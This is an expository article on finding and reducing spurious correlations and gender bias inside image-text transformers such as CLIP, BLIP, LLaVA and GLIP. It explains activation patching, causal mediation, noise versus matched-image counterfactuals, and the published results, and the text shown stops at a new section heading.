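# Tracing and Reducing Spurious Correlations Inside Multimodal Transformers

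## Spurious correlations inside a multimodal transformer, and what tracing them means

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of data, most often an image and text, and produces an answer, a caption or a matching score. Most photographs of ducks and gulls show water, so a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds can get nearly every training example right from the water alone. The link between water and the label "waterbird" is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between a cue and an answer that holds in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. A network that relies on it can mislabel a mallard photographed in a forest as a landbird.

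Tracing that error means finding the parts of the network that carry information about the forest from the pixels to the answer. Researchers do this by changing the input or the network's internal values and measuring how the output changes. Some then try to weaken those parts.

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that if the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. It uses "shortcut" only when a model actually bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Spurious correlations can come from the world, since ducks do live on water, or from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

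Waterbirds is a standard dataset for cases like the mallard in the forest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with photographs of places. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training images have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. These figures imply about 1,120 waterbirds in all, so waterbirds appear in roughly 85% of the training images with a water background, compared with 23% of all training images. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on this data. It fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of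 bird type and background where it did worst, was 60.0%.

Larger models do not reliably escape the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public image-text models on, among other things, pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object can point to the wrong class. Parameter count had a correlation of 0.68 with general recognition accuracy but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on the cars. Two models with almost the same general accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst groups. The size and quality of the training data predicted robustness better than parameter count did. This finding can guide the training of new models, but it does little to explain what happens inside an existing one.

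### Three ways of joining images and text

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens and represents each one as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A text token is a word or a piece of one. For images, the usual method is to cut the picture into small square patches and turn each patch into a vector (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages neighbouring ones down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In the photograph of the mallard, a few tokens cover the bird and most of the rest cover trees. But the layers of the image encoder mix information between tokens, so a token that began as a piece of wing soon holds information about the forest as well.

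Models differ in where the image and the text meet, and this decides which routes a cue can take. CLIP, the best-known example of one design, has an image encoder and a text encoder that run separately. Each produces a single vector, and the model compares the two by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction. To classify the mallard, one encodes the sentences "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and picks the sentence whose vector lies closer to that of the image. The score to watch is

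$$y = \mathrm{sim}(\text{image}, \text{“waterbird”}) - \mathrm{sim}(\text{image}, \text{“landbird”}).$$

The two sentences are the same for every picture, so if changing the background changes *y*, the entire change comes through the image encoder.

GLIP, which finds the objects that a text prompt names, and BLIP, which captions images and answers questions about them, also have image and text encoders, but a fusion module joins them before the output. This module mainly uses cross-attention. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) describes cross-attention as one modality supplying the queries and the other the keys and values, so that a word in the question can draw information from particular image patches. A background cue may then act through the image encoder, the fusion module, or an association on the text side that the image only triggers.

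In most current assistants, a language model combines the image and the text. The standard example is LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It multiplies the patch features *Z* from CLIP's image encoder by a learned matrix *W*. The resulting vectors, *H = WZ*, have the same length as the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the words of the question. LLaVA's training adjusts *W* and the language model but leaves the image encoder frozen, so any tendency to mix bird and background that CLIP's encoder learned in its own training carries over unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL has a similar design but uses a small network instead of a single matrix, and its developers continued training the image encoder together with the rest, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes. A language model also has a language prior, a tendency to favour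 a particular answer based on text patterns alone, whatever the image shows. This prior can reinforce a visual cue or work against it.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

All three designs consist of the same parts. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. An attention head moves information between token positions, while the feed-forward block transforms each position by itself. For every position a head computes a query, and for every position it can draw on, a key and a value. The output of head *h* in layer *l* is

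$$a^{l,h} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V\, W_O,$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, *d* is their length, and *W_O* is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the size of the token vectors. The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into attention weights that sum to one. The weights settle where the head takes information from; *V* and *W_O* settle what it passes on.

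What makes these networks traceable is the way the outputs combine. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component adds its output to it. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified,

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} a^{l,h} + f^{l},$$

where *x* is the stream and *f* the output of the feed-forward block. (Like most authors, they leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream along the way.) The stream at the last layer is therefore a sum with one term per component, and one can take a single term and ask what it does to the answer.

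One can also change the term. Ablation removes it, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over a dataset. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that using the average is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal operation. Activation reweighting is gentler. It multiplies the head's output by a factor α, which amounts to adding (α − 1)·*a* to the stream. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0.5 halves the head's contribution, and 0 removes it. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *CRAFT*, a study of medical image-text models, and remark that the other heads do not redistribute their outputs to compensate. This is true of heads in the same layer, but later layers compute from the altered stream and in practice can make up for part of what is missing.

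### Causes, interventions and effects

A structural causal model is a diagram with equations that states which variables cause which, and so what an intervention would change. For the bird photographs it needs five variables. The species *B* determines the correct label *Y*. It also influences the background *S*, in nature because mallards live on water and in the Waterbirds dataset because its builders paired most waterbirds with water. Species and background together determine the image *I*, and the image determines the network's score *R*:

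$$Y = g(B), \quad S = s(B, U), \quad I = r(B, S), \quad R = f(I),$$

with *U* standing for chance. No arrow runs from *S* to *Y*.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. In practice, do(*S* = water) means repainting the background as water and leaving the bird alone. This differs from selecting the photographs that already show water. About 85% of the water images in the Waterbirds training set show a waterbird, but repainting every background in the set as water would leave the share of waterbirds at 23%, because the intervention doesn't change the labels. It may well change the network's score, since the image depends on *S*, and if it does, the network is using the background. Repainting one photograph in this way is a counterfactual perturbation, which changes one aspect of an input to find out what the model would have done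 if that aspect had been different.

The total effect of the change says how strongly the background sways the answer but nothing about the route. For the route one splits the effect at a chosen component, the mediator. Let *y(i, z)* be the waterbird score minus the landbird score when the network processes image *i* and a chosen head has the output *z*. Write *w* for the mallard on water, *l* for the mallard on land, and *z_w* and *z_l* for the outputs that the head produces by itself on those two images. Then

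$$\text{total effect} = y(w, z_w) - y(l, z_l)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = y(w, z_l) - y(l, z_l)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = y(l, z_w) - y(l, z_l)$$

The direct effect is the change in the model's output when the image changes but the head keeps its old output, so it captures everything that bypasses the head. The indirect effect is the change when the image stays the same and only the head's output changes.

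These definitions reached the study of transformers through text models. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took them from medical statistics, where a drug may act on a patient directly and also by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. They applied them to gender bias in the language model GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change from the first ratio to the second, about 93 here. On a second set of sentences, which tested which person a pronoun refers to, they intervened on the attention heads of the small version of GPT-2. Changing ten of its 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing them all, and the first six heads their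 search selected were in layers 4 and 5. They also noted that the method suits neural networks better than patients, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network under any intervention, while a doctor can never observe the same person both with and without the drug.

### Activation patching, step by step

In practice, activation patching gives the mixed quantities in these formulas, which are the scores on one image when a head's output is replaced with its output on another. It takes three runs of the network. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for it, and notes that most studies have applied it to text-only models.

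1. In the clean run the network processes the mallard on water. The researcher stores the output of every head and notes the score.
2. In the altered run the network processes the same mallard on land, with the same question. The score falls.
3. In the patched run the network processes the land image again, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, the researcher overwrites its output with the one stored from the clean run. Everything downstream then recomputes from the patched value.

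The head's indirect effect is the difference between the scores of the patched and altered runs. Researchers repeat the patched run for each head and average the effect over many image pairs. Zhang and colleagues warn that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of components. The procedure also needs access to internal activations, which is why nearly all the work uses open-weight models. The two images must produce the same number of tokens in the same order, or the stored value will be inserted at the wrong position. Results can also depend on whether the altered image is made by adding noise or by substituting a matched picture.

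The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Image | Head's output taken from | Waterbird minus landbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | mallard on water | water image | +2.0 |
| Altered | mallard on land | land image | −1.0 |
| Patched | mallard on land | water image | +0.8 |

The total effect of the background is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. Restoring the one head raises the score from −1.0 to +0.8, an indirect effect of 1.8, or 60% of the total. The answer also changes from "landbird" to "waterbird", although the image in the patched run still has a forest background.

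The remaining 1.2 is the direct effect only if the head's influence does not depend on what the rest of the network is doing. Checking this takes a fourth run, on the water image with the head's output from the land image. If that run gives +0.5, the direct effect is 1.5, and the direct and indirect effects add up to 3.3, more than the total of 3.0. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects did sum approximately to the total in GPT-2, and called this surprising in such a non-linear model. Effects are even harder to add up for groups of heads, because two heads may do the same job and each seem unnecessary while the other is present.

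A large indirect effect can help locate a spurious correlation, but it doesn't show how to remove it. The patch in the example produces the right answer by giving the network information about a background that isn't in the image. If the head works the same way on a photograph of a woodpecker in a forest, pasting in the same stored value will push that score towards "waterbird" too. The figure of 1.8 also applies to only one score and one pair of images. *FLIP* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which components to test this way, cautions that the conclusions can depend on the researcher's choice of behaviour, metric, examples and kind of ablation.

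### Two meanings of "confounder"

Papers on this subject often promise to remove confounders, and the word covers two different things. In causal statistics a confounder is a common cause: a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. They vary together because both follow the phase of the moon, and holding back the tide would not darken the sky. In the bird photographs the common cause is the species, which settles the label and also makes one background likelier than the other. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025) draws the diagram a little differently, with unobserved confounders that tie the animal to its background, but there too the confounder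 belongs to the process that produced the training data. It was at work before anyone trained a network. (Some authors also call the background itself a confounder; Steinmann and colleagues recommend "shortcut" for that.)

The other meaning concerns the researcher looking for the responsible heads. Suppose the researcher ranks heads by how active they are when the network gives the wrong answer. A head that responds to leaf texture will rank near the top, because forest images contain leaves and are the ones the network gets wrong. But a later layer may cancel the head's output, so that the head plays no part in the error. The researcher is misled by a property of the inputs that affects the head's activity and, by another path, the answer. Zhu and colleagues use "confounder" in this sense. Their list includes visual ambiguity in the image and overlap between the words of the question and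 the answer, either of which can make a head's activity correlate with an output that the head does not cause.

Attention weights can be a poor guide to which heads matter. Kadem and Zheng review experiments on text models in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were often not the ones that mattered for the task, and some prominent heads could be removed with hardly any loss in performance. In image-text models, Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they send to the relevant part of an image. The top 100 heads from two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 in common. When they measured attention from different tokens, such as the words of the question instead of the last token of the prompt, a median of only 49 of the 100 stayed. They then blocked the selected heads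 from attending to the image. This affected the answer more than blocking random heads from the same layers when the heads were chosen by attention from the question's words, but not when they were chosen by attention from the last token, a difference that could not have been seen from the rankings alone.

Patching deals with this second kind of confounder because the researcher sets the head's output directly. The output then no longer varies with leaf texture or ambiguity, so any change in the score comes from the head. Zhu and colleagues state explicitly that they use "intervention" to mean this operation on activations and make no claim about the process that generated the inputs.

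Patching does not address the common cause in the data. It measures how much a head's output changes the score in one trained network, but not whether the network ought to use that information. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the same head could change the score by the same 1.8 and be doing what its makers wanted. Even a successful edit to the head leaves the correlation in the training images, where the next network can learn it. Dealing with the common cause requires some knowledge of how the data arose, which can be used to adjust statistically, with the back-door formula, or to change the training. Sagawa and colleagues changed the training. They labelled each image by its combination of bird and background, minimised the loss on the combination with the highest loss, and stopped training early. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% under ordinary training to 86.0%, while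 average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.2%.

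## BLIP: corrupting an image with noise or swapping in a matched one

Activation patching needs a second input on which the model does worse, and what a trace can show depends on that input. In the mallard example, the second image showed the same bird on land, so a head that changed the score had to be carrying information about the background. The first researchers to patch an image-text model used a less specific change, random noise, because the best-known experiment on a text model had used it.

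That experiment comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which tested the text model GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements it completed correctly. The researchers added noise to the vectors of the words naming each statement's subject. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. The average probability of the correct word fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the single most effective activation at the subject's last token raised it to 19.5%.

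### Noise on every image patch

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, carried the method over to BLIP. When BLIP answers a question, its image encoder turns the picture into 577 vectors, a question encoder reads them through cross-attention, and an answer decoder produces a word. The two text modules have twelve layers each, numbered 0 to 11. Palit and colleagues multiplied all 577 image vectors by random noise before the question encoder received them. They then restored one state at a time, meaning the output of one layer at one token, first in the question encoder and then in the decoder. Their measure was the share of the lost probability that came back:

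$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}},$$

where *p* is the probability of the correct answer. A value of 0 means that the restored state made no difference, and 1 means full recovery.

The questions came from COCO-QA, a set of photographs with questions and one-word answers. Palit and colleagues kept only questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because BLIP got 80.23% of these right. It scored 26.30% on locations and 3.27% on counting. The counting score was low mostly because BLIP wrote digits where the dataset uses words. Over 200 questions with ten runs each, restoring a state in the question encoder helped appreciably only in the last layer, where it helped at every token. In the decoder, layers 9 to 11 mattered most.

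Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process image and text separately until the last layer, or that the last layers might override weaker contributions from earlier ones. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because a state restored at layer 5 still has to pass through six more layers that read the noised image, whereas a state restored at layer 11 goes straight to the decoder. The pattern may therefore be due more to the noise than to where BLIP normally uses the image. Palit and colleagues also had to judge how strong to make the noise. They tried values from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, because weak noise leaves little to restore and strong noise makes restoration impossible.

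### Image pairs that differ in one meaning

Palit later worked with Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues on an alternative to noise. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2025), they argued that noised vectors are unlike any the model processes in normal use, so its components may behave abnormally. Their method, NOTICE, replaces the original photograph with one that differs in a single element of meaning, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy lying on grass.

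The objection draws on Zhang and Nanda (2023). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares noise with word replacement in text models. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, the peak in the feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. On a grammatical task in the small GPT-2, the two methods identified different attention heads, and under noise one head that normally helps appeared to do harm. NOTICE cites this work as showing that noise can produce "illusory" results. Zhang and Nanda, however, called their evidence for abnormal behaviour tentative, said they did not claim the noise results were illusory, and found that replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

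NOTICE takes its pairs from three datasets and turns each into questions that name both candidate answers, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP correct | LLaVA correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | an object's colour, shape or texture | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | emotion on a face | 66.1% | 79.3% |

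From each dataset, the group drew 500 questions that BLIP answered correctly, with the right option first in half of them. Scoring required an exact match, including capitalization, which partly explains the low accuracies. Even so, the SVO-Probes traces cover only the minority of questions that BLIP answered correctly.

Golovanevsky and colleagues ran both alterations on BLIP with the same SVO-Probes questions. Adding noise again identified only the last feed-forward layer as important, while swapping in matched images identified early and middle layers. The researchers took this as evidence in favor of matched images, because replacing words in the question gave similar patterns and earlier studies of text models had also found the middle layers important. This agreement is weaker evidence than removing those layers to see whether BLIP fails, an experiment the paper does not report.

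They then patched single cross-attention heads at the word in the question that names the correct answer, and measured the indirect effect defined earlier, which is the rise in logit difference. Three heads had effects at least two standard deviations above the average on all three datasets. Head 0 in layer 3 did so whether the image or the text had changed, head 3 in layer 5 only when the image had changed, and head 11 in layer 0 only when the text had changed. On SVO-Probes and MIT-States, patching raised the logit difference by up to 20% after an image swap and up to 6% after a text swap. The paper concludes that BLIP relies more on the image than on the text. But it does not divide these figures by the total effect of each swap, so the larger figure may only mean that the image swap had a larger total effect.

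Attention maps suggested that the layer 3 head links a noun to the patches that show the object and, on faces, an emotion word to the mouth. They also suggested that the layer 5 head mostly attends away from the named object, and that the layer 0 head reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that otherwise attract much of it. Attention maps are weaker evidence than patching, as the experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B showed. In LLaVA, the choice of token mattered as much as the choice of head. Patching any head at the answer word moved the logit difference by at most 0.016, while patching some heads at the marker that opens the model's turn moved it by as much as 0.4.

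### What each alteration can reveal

Suppose one head in a network passes on the bird's shape and another passes on the background. The clean image is the mallard on water, and the researcher patches each head in turn.

| Altered image | What it changes | Patching the bird head | Patching the background head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | everything | has an effect | has an effect |
| Mallard on land | background | no effect | has an effect |
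| Woodpecker on water | species | has an effect | no effect |
| Woodpecker in a forest | species and background | has an effect | has an effect |

Noise destroys all the information in the image, so restoring either head can help. The trace therefore shows where visual information of any kind flows, but it cannot separate a spurious cue from a legitimate one. The image pair in the second row makes this possible, because the bird head produces the same output in both runs and patching it changes nothing. The last row also pairs natural, plausible photographs, but it is no better than noise for separating the two kinds of cue.

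NOTICE's pairs are often closer to the last row than its description suggests. The puppy and the goat were photographed on different patches of grass, in different light, with different cameras. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds vary within pairs but argue that this does little harm, citing research in which vision transformers recognised objects regardless of their surroundings. That may be good enough for studying how a model recognises puppies, but someone looking for a spurious cue can't assume that the model ignores surroundings, because that is what they are trying to find out. The group also used Stable Diffusion, a generative model, to repaint part of a photograph and leave the rest alone, turning a man sitting on sand into a man sitting on a chair. The traces resembled those from the natural pairs, though the repainted images sometimes had flaws such as extra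 fingers.

Matched pairs also have a limitation, because they reveal only the components that respond to what differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel paired with one about Joe Biden. Patching finds the components that distinguish the two but misses any that detect a political leader in both cases. A researcher therefore has to suspect that the background matters before building a pair that tests for it. Noise doesn't require this guess, which may be one reason researchers still use it, for instance on all visual tokens in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

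The most closely matched pairs consist of an image and an edited copy of it. Vankadaru and DuTell's *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) used such pairs to test eleven open models on pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. The edits turned only the eagle grey, everything except the eagle, or a region of the same area elsewhere. In ten of the eleven models, greying the object weakened the model's preference for the answer in the image more than greying everything else did. Greying the equally large region elsewhere moved the preference by at most 0.13 logits, so the amount of editing alone does not explain the effect.

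They then copied activations from the grey version into the run on the original. The drop in preference came from the image tokens in early layers and from the position where the model produces its answer in late layers. This switch happened between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. That depth shifted when the copied activations came from a different picture of the same scene. The location of the cue therefore isn't a fixed property of the model, because it varies even between two sensible counterfactuals.

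An edit also has to remain after the model preprocesses the image. Three of the models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels, which mostly removed blur applied to the full-size file. Vankadaru and DuTell estimated how strongly image clarity affects a model's choice, and the weights for these three were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01. When they applied the blur and noise after the shrinking, the weights rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33.

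### The prompt is part of the trace

Palit and colleagues asked open questions, while the NOTICE prompts included both answers. More recent work suggests that this difference can change the route by which visual information reaches the answer. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, distinguish two routes in LLaVA-type models. On the direct route, visual information passes from the image tokens straight to the last token of the prompt. On the text-mediated route, it passes first to the words of the question and from there to the last token.

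The researchers mainly used Qwen3-VL-4B, and their cleanest pairs were drawings of coloured shapes that differed only in the feature the question asked about. They ran the model on one drawing while replacing the activations at the question's words, in every layer, with those from the other drawing. If the answer changed to match the other drawing, the model was using the text-mediated route. This happened for 98% of answers about where one shape lay relative to another, but for none when the model had to name a shape. The rate was also 0% when the model had to say where a single shape lay in a drawing, but it was 89.9% when the position question was about photographs that the researchers had flipped from left to right.

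These results came from prompts for one-word answers. When the prompt listed the candidate answers, accuracy at naming shapes stayed at 100%, but patching the question's words changed many of the answers. The list did not change the dominant route for the two spatial tasks. Simple rewording did not change the route in any task, although the share of answers following the text ranged from 86.5% to 98% on the relative-position drawings. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the route depends more on what the prompt requires of the model than on its phrasing.

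In the same study, noise and matched pairs led to different conclusions. When the researchers replaced the picture with random pixels and inserted the question-word activations from a clean run, the model named every drawn shape correctly and 81.9% of the objects in photographs. Those activations evidently hold enough visual information for the task, even though the model did not use them in the matched-pair experiment. Blocking the direct route also left object-naming accuracy unchanged on drawings and raised it by 1.4 points on photographs, because the model switched to a fallback. A researcher with only the noise result could easily have mistaken this fallback for the usual route.

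Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, varied the prompt more widely. They asked ten models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which quadrant of a photograph an object lies in, and gave four lettered options. For each quadrant, they averaged the activations at the word that names the object. The difference between two averages gives a direction, for instance from "top left" to "bottom right". They added five times this difference to the activation at the object's word and measured how much more often the model chose the target quadrant's letter than when they added a random vector of the same length.

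When the prompt asked for the letter alone, the push worked in all ten models but had almost no effect in the earliest layers. It was strongest at layer 12 of Janus-Pro-7B, where it raised the rate of switching to the target letter by 32.5 percentage points. With "Let's think step by step" added, the peak effect fell to 0.6 points or less in eight of the ten models, and to zero in Janus. Telling the model to look carefully and describe where it saw the object restored an effect in all ten. Patching at the last token of the prompt gave different results. On a second dataset, the push moved InternVL3-8B by 11.2 points at the object's word in layer 12 and by 45.5 points at the last token in layer 20.

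The effect disappears under "think step by step" when the letters are read at the first step, but a model told to reason does not usually begin with a letter. Wang and Xu repeated the measurement in three models at the step where the letter appears. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an effect of 12.5 points came back at layer 16, not far below the 16.8 points for the letter-only prompt. In InternVL3-8B it stayed near zero, although the raw score of the target letter rose. The size of the push also matters. When they added the difference once instead of five times, no model moved by more than 5.3 points at the object's word. The experiment therefore shows more about what a strong push can do under each prompt than about how much effect ordinary variation between photographs has.

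A pair can also keep the same image and change only the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with NOTICE, tested five models on images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. The question was either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. Patching between the two runs identified 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads as important. Removing the heads that promoted the switch from the colour shown to the usual colour changed 68 to 96% of answers to the second question, typically back to the colour shown (from red to blue for the strawberry), but only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers to the first. Testing the removal with the first question alone would therefore make these heads seem unimportant.

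More detailed maps may be less stable than the broad routes that Salazar and colleagues describe. In text-only models, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the components found with an original prompt and with paraphrases of it. The overlap (shared components divided by all components found with either wording) stayed above 45% in every comparison, but specific connections between components shifted.

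A trace is therefore specific to the prompt format as well as the model. The layer 3 head in BLIP was found by patching at the correct answer word in questions that contain it, and an open question has no such word to patch. The same limit applies to a head that appears to carry information about the forest behind the mallard. If the researcher found it by asking "Is this a waterbird or a landbird?", they need to repeat the patched runs with "What kind of bird is this?" before anyone scales the head down in a model that will receive both questions.

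## GLIP and LLaVA: gender bias traced by module and by layer

*Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the gender bias in GLIP to the image side, while *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5 responds most to changes in its language layers. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the two studies altered different inputs and measured different outputs, choices that also shaped the traces of BLIP. Zhao and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between the size of a layer's effect and how good a place it is to intervene.

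### A bias score for an object detector

Weng and colleagues gave GLIP photographs together with a list of object names, such as "teddy_bear . handbag . fork", and asked whether it wrongly reports some objects more often in photographs of men than in photographs of women, or the reverse. For each object they computed the false-positive rate (FPR), which is how often GLIP reports the object when it isn't there, and then added up the differences:

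$$\text{bias} = \sum_{\text{objects}} \left| \mathrm{FPR}(\text{object}, \text{men}) - \mathrm{FPR}(\text{object}, \text{women}) \right|$$

On MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the score over 66 kinds of object was 1.434, or about 2.2 percentage points per object. On PASCAL-SENTENCE, which has 20 categories, it was 0.763. GLIP tended to detect non-existent pets and furniture more often in PASCAL-SENTENCE photographs of women, and non-existent vehicles more often in those of men.

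Chance differences never cancel out in this score, because each one counts as positive whatever its direction. To see how much chance contributes, the researchers split the photographs of one gender at random into two halves and compared those. On MSCOCO the score was 0.278 for men and 0.359 for women, far below 1.434. On PASCAL-SENTENCE it was 0.341 and 0.381, so chance could explain nearly half of the 0.763. (The halves are smaller than the full sets, which makes these figures somewhat too high as estimates of chance.)

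Weng and colleagues then changed the input in two ways. "Mask-gender" covers the pixels that show the person, and "replace-gender" changes "man" or "woman" in the text to "person". Later they tried to blur gender in the features each encoder produces.

| Change | Score on MSCOCO | Score on PASCAL-SENTENCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Person masked | 0.967 (−33%) | 0.664 (−13%) |
| Neutral wording | 1.212 (−15%) | 0.720 (−6%) |
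| Gender blurred in image features | 1.118 (−22%) | 0.694 (−9%) |
| Gender blurred in text features | 1.322 (−8%) | 0.754 (−1%) |

In every comparison, changing the image lowered the score more than changing the text did. But the text had little gender information to remove. The sample prompt in the paper lists only objects, and the paper doesn't explain where "man" or "woman" would appear in it. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that such simple text probably contributed to the result.

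To trace the effect of masking through the network, the researchers ran GLIP on the original photograph but replaced the outputs of the image encoder's attention heads with those from the masked photograph. They started with the first layer and added one layer at a time. The indirect effect grew as they added layers, reaching about 53% of the effect of masking the input. The same procedure in the fusion module lowered the MSCOCO score by up to 0.260.

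From this they conclude that the image encoder contributes more to the bias than the fusion module does. Their MSCOCO figures do not clearly support that ranking, because 0.260 is 56% of the 0.467 by which masking lowered the score. The two shares also overlap, because information from the image encoder has to pass through the fusion module to reach the output and can count towards both.

Masking changes only the image, and the image enters GLIP only through the image encoder, so the encoder as a whole must carry the entire effect of masking. The 53% is the share of that effect reproduced by replacing the encoder's attention heads. The rest presumably travels through other parts of the encoder, such as the feed-forward blocks.

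For the remedy, Weng and colleagues added two small networks to the image encoder. One finds the face in the photograph and the other guesses the person's gender. The system then pastes a stock face of the other gender over the original. If *I* is the original photograph, *I′* the version with the new face and *E* the encoder, GLIP continues with

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[E(I) + E(I')\right].$$

This produced the reductions of 22% and 9%. Average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 46.6 to 46.2 on MSCOCO and from 17.6 to 17.3 on LVIS, another detection dataset. The equivalent averaging on the text side did not lower accuracy but produced much smaller reductions.

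The method doesn't alter the heads or layers that the researchers traced, so its success supports working on the image rather than the text but doesn't test the findings about individual heads and layers. The 9% reduction on PASCAL-SENTENCE is a drop of only 0.069, which is small compared with chance scores of 0.34 to 0.38, although using the same photographs before and after removes some of the noise.

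### What masking a person removes

Covering a person hides their clothes, posture and anything they are holding as well as their gender, so the bias score can fall for reasons unrelated to gender. Suppose GLIP wrongly reports a handbag in 6% of the photographs of women and 3% of those of men, and covering the person halves both rates because no one is visible who might be carrying a bag. The difference shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, which lowers the score, but GLIP still makes the mistake twice as often with women. Masking an equally large area elsewhere in the photograph, as Vankadaru and DuTell did, would help to show whether the score falls because gender is hidden or for other reasons. Weng and colleagues do not report such a control.

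A mask also leaves a good deal of gender information in place. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to distinguish photographs of women from photographs of men after removing various parts of the picture. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random photograph of a woman and a random photograph of a man in the right order, so guessing gives 50%.

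| What the classifier could see (MSCOCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Everything except the person, hidden along the outline | 79.6% |
| Everything except the person, hidden by a rectangle | 70.8% |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| Only the average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

Women filled 18% of the image on average and men 13%. The classifiers associated athletic scenes with men and city backgrounds with women. Meister and colleagues trained each classifier on the altered photographs, so these figures show what information remains after masking but not whether GLIP uses it.

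GLIP's scores suggest that it uses some of the information left in the image when the person is masked. The MSCOCO score with masking was still 0.967, roughly three times the level for random splits of one gender. The scene is a likely reason. If a sports field leads GLIP to falsely detect a baseball glove, and photographs of men show more sports fields, the score will rise even if GLIP ignores the person. The spurious correlation is then between the scene and the object, as with water and waterbirds.

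Other measures of gender bias have the same weakness. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, asked six models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared how often they answered "yes" for men and for women. In LLaVA-OneVision, blacking out 10% of the objects in the photographs changed this difference by 20.1% on average, and lightly blurring the backgrounds of the MSCOCO photographs changed it by 166%. In a separate test, the edits did not affect which gender human viewers saw.

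### A swapped gender word in LLaVA and related models

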